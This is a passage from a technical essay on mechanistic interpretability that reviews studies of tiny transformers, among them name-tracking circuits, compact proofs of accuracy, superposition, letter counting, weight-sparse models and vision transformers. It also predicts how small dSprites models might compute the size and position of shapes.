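*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a task in which the model has to keep track of names. Each input has three names, two of which are the same, followed by a marker where the model has to give the name that appears once. After "Anna Ben Ben" the answer is Anna, and after "Anna Ben Anna" it is Ben. There are six names and 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, and the models have over 400 weights, so they could reach perfect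 accuracy by memorising the answers.

A one-layer model with one head failed. It attended about equally to the first two names and gave each a probability of about one half. A model with two heads and the same number of weights got every sequence right.

According to Adhikari, one of the two heads adds, raising the scores of both names, and the other contrasts, raising the score of the right name and lowering that of the wrong one. If each head changes each score by 1, the right name ends up with 2 and the wrong name with 0.

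Adhikari supports this in several ways. When projected onto the name vectors, the adding head's output is closest to the sum of the two names and the contrasting head's is closest to their difference, though the separation isn't clean. When Adhikari replaced all six name vectors with their average, the adding head still attended to the first two places, so it seems to rely on position. In the same test, the contrasting head attended mainly to the third place. A model trained without position vectors reached only about 70% accuracy.

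Adhikari writes that the contrasting head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated, but this can't be right for individual sequences. In a one-layer model, the marker's query is the same for every sequence, so the ratio of attention on the first place to attention on the second must be the same for "Anna Ben Ben" and "Anna Ben Anna".

Adhikari's attention maps average over many sequences, which can create this pattern. Suppose a head attends only to Anna. In "Anna Ben Ben", all its attention goes to the first place, and in "Ben Anna Anna", it splits evenly between the second and third. The first name is the unrepeated one in both sequences, and on average it gets half of the attention while the second gets a quarter. The other two sequences give the mirror image. The averaged maps therefore suggest that the head attends to the unrepeated name, although it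 attends only to Anna. Maps of single sequences would show what Adhikari's head attends to.

The model could also solve the task with a simpler algorithm, by adding the first two names and subtracting the third. Removing the adding head would show whether it does this or follows Adhikari's version. If the remaining head contrasts the two names, the right name will still score highest. If it only subtracts the third name, the right name will tie with the four names that aren't in the sequence. Adhikari doesn't report this test, which would take a moment to run on all 60 sequences.

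#### Two layers with one head each

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. The third name has its own query in the first layer, so it can attend to an earlier name that differs from it. The attention maps fit this, as the third name in "Anna Ben Ben" attends more to Anna than to the earlier Ben. In the second layer, the marker attends to the third place, where the first layer has collected information about the answer.

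To test how the second layer uses that information, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the queries, keys or values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. Adhikari concludes in the text that the model relies mainly on queries and values, but in the abstract credits "query-key interactions", even though the keys mattered least. The version published in July 2026, Adhikari (2026), has the same wording.

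The large effect of the values supports the idea that the marker reads a name collected at the third place. The even larger effect of the queries is harder to explain, because the marker could always attend to the third place without the first layer's output. A model that had only lost the information about the names would still be right sometimes. For example, naming the same person every time gives 10 correct answers out of 60. An accuracy near zero suggests that the ablated model either picks the repeated name or outputs something that isn't a name. Subtracting the first layer's output also removes any constant part that the query needs. Replacing the output with its average over all sequences would keep that part and remove only the information about the names.

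### Predictions for position

The predictions below assume that a trained position model, like the hand-built ones, computes the soft centre, which is the average position of the white pixels. Nobody has tested these predictions on a trained model.

The 8 by 8 attention picture should be nearly flat, because every white pixel adds about the same amount, β, to its patch's score. The 64 position numbers in the attention rule should also be nearly equal. β could be negative. If attention is weak, a head that attends slightly less to white patches carries the same information, and the matrix O can reverse the sign.

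The location should come from the values. For any two columns, the position numbers for the difference between their scores should change steadily from left to right and be the same in every row of patches. For any two rows, they should change steadily from top to bottom. If the model also corrects for where the white pixels lie within each patch, the matching 8 by 8 pictures should have the same kind of gradient.

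When attention is weak, the attention map is almost uniform, and a researcher might conclude from it that the head does nothing. Subtracting 1/65 from every weight and magnifying the result should reveal the shape, with differences in weight between patches proportional to the differences in their number of white pixels.

The table gives predictions for upright squares, calculated from the two hand-built models. Each patch swap exchanges one patch of a 16-pixel square with an empty patch three places to the right. The full patch comes from a square that covers exactly four patches, and the half-covered patch comes from a square shifted four pixels sideways from that position.

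| Change | Weak attention (β = 0.0001) | Strong attention (β = 0.108) |
|---|---|---|
| Set Q to zero | Every answer within one column and row of the centre | Every answer at the centre |
| Use the attention weights from another image with a square of the same size | The other image's answer, give or take one column and row | The other image's answer |
| Swap a full patch | Six columns to the right | Six columns to the right |
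| Swap a half-covered patch | Three columns to the right | About a third of a column |
| Turn each patch an even grey with the same total brightness | One column off at a quarter of horizontal positions for 10- and 12-pixel squares, otherwise the same column | No change |

Moving the half-covered patch distinguishes the two versions most clearly. It holds an eighth of the white pixels, so with weak attention, moving it 24 pixels shifts the estimate by three pixels. With strong attention, it gets only 1.4% of the attention, so moving it hardly changes the estimate. A trained model's β may lie between those of the two versions. The researcher can read β from the attention picture and calculate the expected shifts before running the test. Swapping two patches doesn't require access to the weights, since exchanging them in the image has the same effect.

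An image with two squares would also be a good test, though dSprites has no such images. Suppose a square 10 pixels wide is centred on column −10 and one 20 pixels wide is centred on column 10, in the same row. The larger square has four times the area, so a weak-attention model should output column 6. A model that locates only one of the squares would output −10 or 10.

A clear failure in any of these tests would count against the soft centre. If swapping patches changes the answer by amounts unrelated to the number of white pixels, the model may have memorised something about particular positions. Stripes or bright borders in the attention picture would suggest that the head detects edges. A model with a width well above 3 has more capacity for such alternatives.

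### Predictions for size

A size model could work in at least two ways. The head may average the patches evenly, so that the area comes entirely from the value vectors, as in the hand-built model. Or it may measure how much attention the object draws away from everything else. These predictions are also untested.

In the second method, the patches pass nothing on, and only the CLS token has a value vector that matters. If the CLS token's own score is zero and β is small, the share of attention it keeps for itself is about

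1 / (65 + βA)

where A is the number of white pixels. This share falls steadily as the square grows, so the readout can convert it into a size. This also works at width 2, and the total number of weights is the same as for the even average.

This only works if the attention is weak. At β = 0.108, the CLS token gets 1/1,471 of the attention when the image shows a 14-pixel square with one corner on a corner of the patch grid, and 1/1,210 when it shows a 16-pixel square centred on a patch. The smaller square draws more attention because it has more white pixels in nearly full patches, so the model would confuse the two sizes.

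The two methods react in opposite ways to the same changes.

| Change | Even average | Attention drawn from the CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| Set Q to zero | No change | Same answer for every image |
| Use the attention weights from another image | No change | The other image's answer |
| Give every patch the same value vector | Same answer for every image | No change |

Trained models may well mix the two methods, because nothing in ordinary training pushes Q to exactly zero. Each change would then do some damage, and neither method alone would explain the model.

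With either method, the model measures total area, not the width of an object. Two separate squares, each 10 pixels wide, have 200 white pixels in total, so the model should output the size of a single square 14 pixels wide, which has 196. If it outputs the smallest size, it is using some other method.

### When an explanation is complete

Passing a few ablation tests isn't enough to show that an explanation is complete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from small networks that combine two permutations. Earlier researchers had supported their explanation of such networks by changing values inside one and checking the results. Wu and colleagues made the same changes in a network where that explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction. They conclude that such tests can be strong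 evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for it.

Gross and colleagues use a stricter test, called a compact proof. Someone who understands a model should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values least favourable to the right answer. If the model still gives the right answer, the guarantee covers that input. A good explanation gives a guarantee that is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation to check.

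Running the model that finds the largest of four numbers on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and requires no understanding of how the model works. Gross and colleagues used the fact that the head's output is a weighted average to check fewer sequences. If the model is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. Checking only these simple sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proves that the accuracy is at least 95.3%.

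| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simple sequences only | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, mainly because each matrix in the model differs slightly from a simple pattern. If a proof assumes that the errors in all the matrices combine in the worst possible way, the total can be far larger than the real error, and the guarantee becomes worthless. The guarantees were stronger for seeds whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern.

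Wu and colleagues show that a proof can also reveal where an explanation fails. They trained 100 networks on the same task and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For about half, the guarantee was close to zero, although all 100 were almost perfectly accurate. Many of the networks with poor guarantees deviated from their explanation, which an analysis of a single network could easily have missed. But a poor guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may set the guarantee lower than necessary.

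dSprites has so few squares that nobody needs a proof to learn a model's accuracy. Running all 239,616 through a width-2 model takes about 6.3 billion multiplications. A compact proof would still measure how well a researcher understands the model. Suppose attention is exactly even and the gap between the right class's score and a rival's is

b + Σ wᵢ

where the sum runs over the white pixels, wᵢ is the weight of a pixel's place within its patch, and b is a constant. If every wᵢ is within ε of the average weight w, the gap is at least b + wA − εA. The researcher only has to check that this is positive for the smallest and largest area of each size, against each of the five rivals. That is 60 comparisons, plus some arithmetic to find ε.

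With the scores of the hand-built model, the tightest case is the 20-pixel square against the 18-pixel class. The proof works as long as no pixel weight differs from the average by more than 9.5%. A trained model may exceed this limit and still be accurate, because the errors often cancel. For an upright 16-pixel square, which covers every place within a patch equally often, they cancel completely. A proof that uses this cancellation would give a stronger guarantee for the same weights. Position will probably be harder to prove, since pixels on opposite sides of a shape shift the estimate in opposite directions, and a proof that assumes the worst-case error for each pixel loses most of the cancellation.

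So far, people have written most compact proofs by hand, each for one model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to derive them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal values into separate features. The method gave useful guarantees for single MLP layers but not for a whole model. Other researchers check an explanation without aiming for a short proof. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver tests whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program over a stated range of inputs, and can return an input where they differ. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends an observation about attention on one input to a guarantee for a limited range of changes to that input. These methods are most useful when there are too many inputs to list.

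The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an even more demanding standard. In *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small models, ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a model's accuracy from its structure instead of from samples. ARC then adds up how surprising the explanation's findings are, in bits. For full understanding, the total shouldn't exceed the number of bits that training used to select the model.

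ARC's smallest example is a recurrent network with 10 weights that has to find the smaller of two numbers. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in different regions of the input takes another 4. In two regions, a pair of coefficients has to match to about one part in 2,048, which adds 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly as much as training had to find. The analysis predicts an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

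The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. The same researchers could not fully explain a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, though they worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute. They used the idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and most neurons in the trained network have no known counterpart in it. The hand-built models for size and position could mislead a researcher in the same way. A researcher can use them to decide what to look for in a trained model, but the trained model may work differently.

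## Whether the smallest model is the easiest to understand

ARC's 432-weight network has fewer weights than the hand-built position model, yet nobody has fully explained it, so a low weight count does not guarantee that a model is easy to understand. Small models do have advantages to someone trying to understand them, but these come from different kinds of smallness, and making a model smaller in one way sometimes makes it larger in another.

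### What a small model spares the reader

In an attention-only model, information at each layer can pass through any one of H heads or bypass them all in the residual stream. Over L layers, this gives (1 + H)ᴸ routes from input to output. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers to write the model as a sum with one term per route, so they can study each term separately. A model with one layer of two heads has three routes, while one with four layers of eight heads each has 9⁴ = 6,561. Vadi's four-layer attention-only model has that many if, like the one-layer model, it has eight heads per layer.

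This number understates how complicated the deeper model is, because it leaves out how the model computes its attention weights. With the earlier layers' attention fixed, each query and each key in the fourth layer is a sum over 9³ = 729 routes. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it has 729² = 531,441 terms.

A model with one layer and one head has only two routes from input to output. One carries only the CLS token's starting vector, which is the same for every image, so all information about the image takes the other route.

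Counting routes favours models with fewer layers and heads, but not narrower ones, because width does not affect the number of routes. It can also rank models differently from counting weights. The two-layer position model of width 3 has fewer weights than the one-layer model of width 4, but four routes instead of two.

A narrow model also has fewer basic pictures to explain. At width d, the embedding reduces each patch to d weighted sums of its pixels, so the 8 by 8 pictures for the attention rule and the class scores are all mixtures of d basic pictures. A size model of width 2 has seven pictures mixed from two basic ones, and a position model of width 3 has 65 mixed from three. A model of width 64 could have 64 unrelated pictures.

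A researcher can also plot every vector in a model of width 2 exactly, as with the model that finds the last even number. Tiny models train quickly, so a researcher can check an explanation on hundreds of seeds.

### When features have to share directions

The main argument against the narrowest model is that it may use superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a model has to record which of three features are present but has only two dimensions. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It adds the directions of the features that are present, then reads each feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction.

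| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.25, it is right unless all three occur together, which produces the same stored vector as an empty input. This error matters little if the three features rarely or never coincide, but the stored vector is harder for a person to interpret. Feature 1 at full strength also produces readings for features 2 and 3, and anyone explaining the model has to show why these do no harm. A third dimension would add weights, but the model would be simpler to explain because each feature could have its own axis and would not affect the other readings.

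The position model fits 64 answers into three dimensions, so its readout directions overlap. In the hand-built version, the directions for columns 10 and 11 are only about one degree apart. This overlap is easy to understand because neighbouring columns are similar and the directions follow a smooth curve from left to right. The model stores only three quantities, the area and the two sums of coordinates, each in its own dimension. A much wider model could instead learn 32 unrelated column detectors, which would take longer to describe. For position, a narrow model may therefore be easier to understand, because it has to use the coordinates.

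In the one-layer family, a researcher can also multiply the matrices together and ignore the individual directions. An MLP makes this harder because its nonlinear step prevents the matrices on either side from being combined. Information to and from its units also has to pass through the much narrower residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call the values in such a channel "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret.

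With layer normalisation, the smallest model that recognises size would be harder to explain than a slightly larger one. Explaining the width-2 model would have to include the tiny constant that preserves its pixel count, which a width-3 model doesn't need.

### Counting letters with different widths

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied how a model's dimensions determine how it counts. The task is to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. The main experiments, from a later version of the paper (2025), use sequences of ten letters from a 32-letter alphabet and models with one layer and one attention head. They tested 14 widths and 14 MLP sizes, both from 1 to 128, with five runs for each combination.

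They describe two methods, relation-based and inventory-based counting. In relation-based counting, attention compares each letter with the others. The result is in a single direction, so an MLP with one hidden unit can read the count. In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the letters, and the mixture contains the counts of all of them. The MLP must then pick out the count for the current letter, which takes one hidden unit per letter, or 32 in total.

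Ordinary softmax attention can't do relation-based counting by itself. Its attention weights always add up to one, so averaging a signal that every letter carries gives the same result whatever the count. Adding a token at the start of the sequence solves this, because that token's share of the attention can vary with the count. Without the start token, softmax models came close to 100% accuracy only when the width and the number of hidden units were both at least about 32.

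With 32 letters, every letter can have its own direction at right angles to the others if the width is 32 or more. Perfect solutions also exist at smaller widths, where the directions overlap. The table gives widths at which Behrens and colleagues prove that a solution exists for 32 letters and sequences of ten.

| Type of attention | Hidden units | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights that ignore the letters | 32 | 29 |
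| Compares letters, no softmax | 1 | 30 |
| Compares letters, no softmax | 32 | 8 |
| Compares letters, softmax, start token | 1 | 8 |
| Compares letters, softmax, no start token | 32 | 8 |

(Behrens and colleagues print 7, but their formulas give 8.) The first three rows assume that the letters' directions overlap as little as mathematically possible. Behrens and colleagues couldn't find such directions for widths 29 and 30, and in the third row their best explicit construction has width 12. With softmax and a start token, they could set the weights of a width-4 model by hand. This model needs very high numerical precision, and no trained model found a solution that small. Litzenberger expected the same gap between hand-set and trained models for his adder.

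At small widths, the directions for different letters overlap, so one letter contributes slightly to another's count. The answer is still right if the total error is too small to reach the next whole number, or if the softmax suppresses the overlap. An explanation of a small model therefore has to show why these errors don't change the answer, which isn't necessary for a model of width 32.

Reducing the MLP, however, makes the model easier to understand. With one hidden unit, only relation-based counting is possible, so a researcher knows which method to expect. With 32 or more, some models could use either method. Behrens and colleagues looked for traces of both in the MLP's weights but couldn't tell whether these models use one or a mixture. For counting letters, the easiest model to understand may therefore have a small MLP and a fairly large width, rather than the fewest weights.

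This study also supports one of the two predicted methods for size, in which the model measures how much attention the shape draws away from the CLS token. In one trained counting model, which is 99.9% accurate, the start token's share of attention measures the count. Training can evidently produce this kind of method, at least for letters.

#### Shrinking one part changes another

Shrinking a model can also change its method without changing its accuracy. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer models to add 7 to a three-digit number. Cutting the MLP from 256 hidden units to 64 left accuracy at 100% but moved some of the computation into attention. They measured this by removing one part at a time and counting the digits the model still got right.

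| Model | With MLP removed | With attention removed |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hidden units | 11.9% | 32.3% |
| 64 hidden units | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Four MLPs of 64 units, one used per token | 44.3% | 16.8% |

These are averages over five seeds, and guessing a digit gives about 10% accuracy. The last model has about as many weights as the first, so the total number of weights doesn't determine how a model splits the computation between its parts. Removing a whole part is as crude a test here as it was for Adhikari's two-layer model. But Smithline and Mascioli also measured how much attention contributes to the right answer's score in the intact models, and found about 40% for the first and 60% for the last.

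An explanation of how one model recognises size or position may not hold for the next smaller model. This matters most once the search includes models with MLPs, because a one-layer attention-only model has only its attention head to compute the answer.

### A wider model that sorts more clearly

*Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* has the most direct test of whether extra width makes a model easier to understand. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 models to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. The models have a single attention head, no MLP, and widths from 2 to 128. They were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the sort and a penalty of 0.001 for each step that didn't complete it.

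The explanation is that the last token's attention scores are lower for lower numbers, and that the model then swaps the neighbours with the largest gap between their scores. Bhalla and colleagues tested the first part by measuring what share of number pairs the scores put in the right order, where random scores would get 50%.

For sequences of six, accuracy levelled off at a small width, and 99.2% of the models wider than 16 sorted perfectly. But the order in the attention scores kept improving until a width of about 30, where it reached 87%. For sequences of eight, the order in the accurate models' attention scores levelled off at 78%, also at a width of about 30. The model that best fits the explanation is therefore wider than the narrowest one that sorts well.

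Even the wide models fit it only partly, since 87% still leaves about two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Across the accurate models, the largest gap matched the chosen swap about 76% of the time, which leaves about a quarter of the swaps unexplained. One of the two largest gaps matched the chosen swap more than 90% of the time.

A low score also doesn't prove that a narrow model is hard to understand, because the model may use another simple method that nobody looked for. Bhalla and colleagues found that some narrow models resorted to fixing the most obvious local error, and these models also sorted less well. To compare accurate models fairly, a researcher would have to look for the best explanation at each width instead of applying the same one to all of them.

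### Do larger vision models have clearer units?

If superposition comes from a lack of space, much larger models might be easier to read, since they could give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine vision models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. They gave people reference images showing what a unit responds to and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly and which only weakly. The study collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

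People were right about 80% of the time with natural reference images, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy varied little between models. Their scores did not improve with larger models or larger training datasets. People scored slightly lower on the newer designs, including a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model in the study.

These results count against the idea that making a model larger is enough to make its units clearer, but they don't show that small models are clear. All nine models were far larger than one for dSprites, and they differed in design as well as size. The test also measured whether people could recognise what activates a unit, not whether they could explain how units work together. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to train models specifically to be interpretable.

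### More weights, but mostly zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of the weights forced to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

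They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the circuit with the fewest connections that still worked when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. At the same overall performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

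Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number of nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrank the circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and improved the predictions. The larger model has more possible places for its connections and fewer connections per neuron.

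The hand-built size model shows how a larger model can be easier to understand. With 8-pixel patches, it has 286 weights, of which 79 are nonzero, and 64 of those only count the pixels in a patch. With one-pixel patches, a single weight can do this. The model then has 8,224 weights, 29 times as many, but only 16 are nonzero, which leaves a fifth as many to explain.

One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues analysed also resembles the size model. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested, using an attention head that spreads its attention evenly and averages a signal for opening brackets. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list should dilute the average, and found that the full model did fail on long lists. The size model doesn't have this weakness because its number of tokens never changes.

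Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. The blog post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a "terrible cost", but says weight sparsity is a straightforward way to guarantee that features interact sparsely. The extra computation would hardly matter for a size or position model.

#### Small circuits can mislead

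A small circuit isn't necessarily the one that the full model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found problems with how Gao and colleagues extract them. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found one with only about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for a circuit that chooses the right pronoun.

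Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly, whereas in the full model it focused on the name. Drori criticises the extraction, not sparse training itself. A model with a few hundred weights that does only one task avoids this problem, because the researcher can explain the whole model without extracting a circuit.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time, so they didn't have to choose a task. They removed the weight and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". To pass, the rule had to meet two thresholds. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least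 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to keep working on new text.

Short rules passed the test reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The fairest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%, because those two models have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity seems to help considerably, but even in the sparse models, most of the sampled weights had no short rule that passed reliably. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

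### Three different targets

Given these results, a researcher might minimise the total number of weights, the number of nonzero weights, or the length of an adequate explanation. For size and position, these criteria lead to different choices of model.

| Target | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest weights | Width 2, 8-pixel patches: 286 weights | Width 3, 8-pixel patches: 615 weights |
| Fewest nonzero weights | Width 2, one-pixel patches: 16 nonzero out of 8,224 | Width 3, 8-pixel patches: 453 nonzero out of 615 |
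| Shortest adequate explanation | The model closest to a plain pixel count, at any width | The model closest to the average position of the white pixels, at any width |

The counts of nonzero weights come from the hand-built models, so a cleverer design might lower them. Recognising position doesn't benefit from one-pixel patches because it needs a pair of coordinates for every patch. The weak-attention design has 693 nonzero weights with 4-pixel patches and 933 with 16-pixel patches, both higher than 453.

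A researcher could use Gao and colleagues' method to train a model to have few nonzero weights. The trained model would be easier to compare with the hand-built one, but the result would no longer show what ordinary training finds.

A model with fewer nonzero weights can need a longer explanation. The strong-attention position model has fewer than the weak-attention one, but explaining its answers also means accounting for the errors caused by empty and partly covered patches. For the weak-attention model, the average position of the white pixels is nearly the whole explanation.

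The length of an explanation is the target closest to the project's original purpose, but the hardest to measure. A researcher could use ARC's count of bits or, more simply, fix a short rule in advance and test how well it predicts the trained model's answers, including its mistakes. For size, the rule could be to choose the class whose area is closest to the pixel count. The researcher could train ten models with different seeds at each width from 2 to 16, discard those that fail the accuracy test, and compare how well the rule predicts the rest.

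Nobody has yet compared the fit at different widths for either task. If the fit keeps improving above the smallest width that passes, the size task would resemble the sorting task. It could also get worse, because a wider model has more room for leftover random weights and for methods nobody has thought of. In the one-layer attention-only family, the narrowest model that recognises size seems likely to be among the easiest to understand, since two basic pictures account for all seven. Position is harder to predict, because its hand-built solution depends on very weak attention and training may find a different method at each width.

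## Whether the findings carry over to large vision models

Even a complete explanation of a width-3 position model would describe a network trained only on white squares. In a photograph, the background isn't black, there are usually several objects, and the important one can be darker than its surroundings. Large models also have a different training goal, because a photograph's label normally names what is in it. Moving a dog to another corner doesn't change the label, so a good classifier's answer shouldn't depend on position.

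The findings could carry over if the simple mechanism recurs as a component of larger models, as Elhage and colleagues expected of a head they found in tiny language models. For position, that component would average coordinates, giving more weight to those on the object. A 12-layer network could use this step even if it first needed many other steps to find the object.

The findings may not carry over to large vision models, because a network trained on an invented domain may use methods that are never needed for real images. A large model can also use other means, such as MLPs, many attention heads, and layers that build on the results of earlier layers.

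### The same task with two algorithms

Two models can differ in this way even when they train on the same task. In one toy comparison, two attention-only transformers learned to continue strings of six letters repeated four times. One had a single layer, modified so that each key also carried information about the previous letter, and the other had two ordinary layers. Their test losses were similar, at 1.24 and 1.40.

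The two models' weights and attention patterns suggested different algorithms. The one-layer model mostly copies the letter six places before the one it is predicting. The two-layer model seems to find the first occurrence of the current letter and copy the letter after it. These rules agree on every training string, but not on a string that opens with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. The table gives each model's loss on two possible continuations, and the typical probability per letter that this loss implies.

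| Continuation | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first block, XYZRST | 0.99 (37%) | 0.73 (48%) |
| Repeats the latest block, ABCDEF | 0.73 (48%) | 6.42 (0.2%) |

The one-layer model slightly favours a continuation that the two-layer model gives almost no probability. This preference is too weak for the one-layer model to be strictly copying from six places back, so that rule doesn't fully describe it. Even so, someone who had explained only the one-layer model would have predicted the two-layer model's behaviour wrongly.

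The toy models also learned tricks that suit only their task. They suppress immediate repeats of a letter, and their loss rose to 2.31 on strings with doubled letters, such as AABBCC. Some heads lower the scores of several recent letters, which probably helps because each string contains only six letters, so ruling out a few leaves few options. A large language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so ruling out a few would help it much less.

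dSprites invites similar tricks. Every image has exactly one shape, which never crosses the frame and covers at most about a tenth of the image. A tiny model can depend on any of these facts without losing accuracy, and none of them holds for photographs.

### Position in large models

Joseph found the first-layer heads "extremely geometric" when she looked at the attention maps of a ViT for photographs. She named some of the patterns the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head. The Modulus Head presumably attends at regular intervals along the list of patches, as a head that follows one column would. The geometry fascinated Joseph because the list has no explicit rows, columns or corners. But the position vectors mark each patch's place, and training can arrange them to reflect the grid.

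These heads appear to choose patches by their place in the image. The predicted position circuit does almost the opposite, because its attention depends on the white pixels and its values carry the coordinates. A head that always attends to the corners is more like the rule that counts white pixels in the top half. Joseph's evidence is also preliminary, since she identified the heads by looking at their attention maps and reported no ablations of them.

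Another of her observations is more relevant to position. She passed the vectors of individual patches through the readout that normally receives only the CLS token. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the readout labelled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet", although the model had been trained only to name one class per image. Such a model keeps an object's location in the sense that the patches showing the cat are the ones labelled "cat", and it may never need to turn this into a pair of coordinates.

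*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a more systematic search using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each internal vector with a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers annotated 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, in three models: a ViT trained on labelled photographs, CLIP (trained to match photographs with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on photographs without labels). They also searched automatically for features that respond to position. In the ViT's early layers, some features respond to a particular row, column or patch. In deeper layers these patterns are more diffuse, probably because attention has mixed information from different places. Together, the position features cover the whole grid.

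These features track where a patch is, which the network already receives in its position vectors, so they don't show that it computes where an object is. They also look more like separate row and column detectors than like one coordinate that rises steadily from left to right. This may be partly due to the method, since a sparse autoencoder can use only a few features at a time and would tend to split a smooth gradient into separate features.

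An early feature in at least one large ViT detects L-shaped corners that fit the patch grid but doesn't respond when the same corner is split across patches. The strong-attention position model has a similar problem with partly covered patches, so both models are sensitive to the grid.

The same researchers connected features into circuits that explain the predictions of the ViT trained on labelled photographs. These circuits had a faithfulness score of 94%, compared with 30% for random circuits. However, to keep the circuits readable, the researchers averaged each feature over all tokens. They therefore lost track of which patch each feature was active in, so the circuits can't show how information about an object's location reaches the CLS token.

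### From patches to objects

In dSprites, finding the object is trivial because every white pixel belongs to it. A model for photographs first has to determine which patches belong together. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studied this with synthetic images only slightly more complex than those in dSprites. Each image shows two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the model has to judge whether they match in both. The researchers fine-tuned large pretrained ViTs on 6,400 images, placing every object entirely inside a single patch or a group of four patches. They measured how much of each head's attention stayed within an object, using 1,000 images.

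In CLIP, an object's patches attend strongly to one another throughout the first six layers, most of all in layer 3. Attention to the other object builds up gradually and peaks in layer 6. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual stage and the relational stage. In a harder task, the model sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Attention within objects peaked first, then within pairs, then between pairs. CLIP and DINOv2 got at least 97% of held-out images right on both tasks.

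The researchers also found that the model's early vectors hold colour and shape in separate parts, and they could replace one property without disturbing the other. The two stages appeared again with realistic rendered scenes, which suggests that synthetic images can be a fair way to study a large model.

It is less clear that a tiny model trained on such images would work the same way. When Lepori and colleagues trained a ViT on the matching task from random weights, almost none of its heads kept their attention within objects. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, also showed no clear sequence of stages on the harder task. A dSprites model starts from random weights too, so in this respect it is more like the ViT trained from scratch than like CLIP. The comparison is imperfect, though, because that ViT may have learned the task less well. Lepori and colleagues found that a deficiency in either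 stage can prevent a model from learning a general solution.

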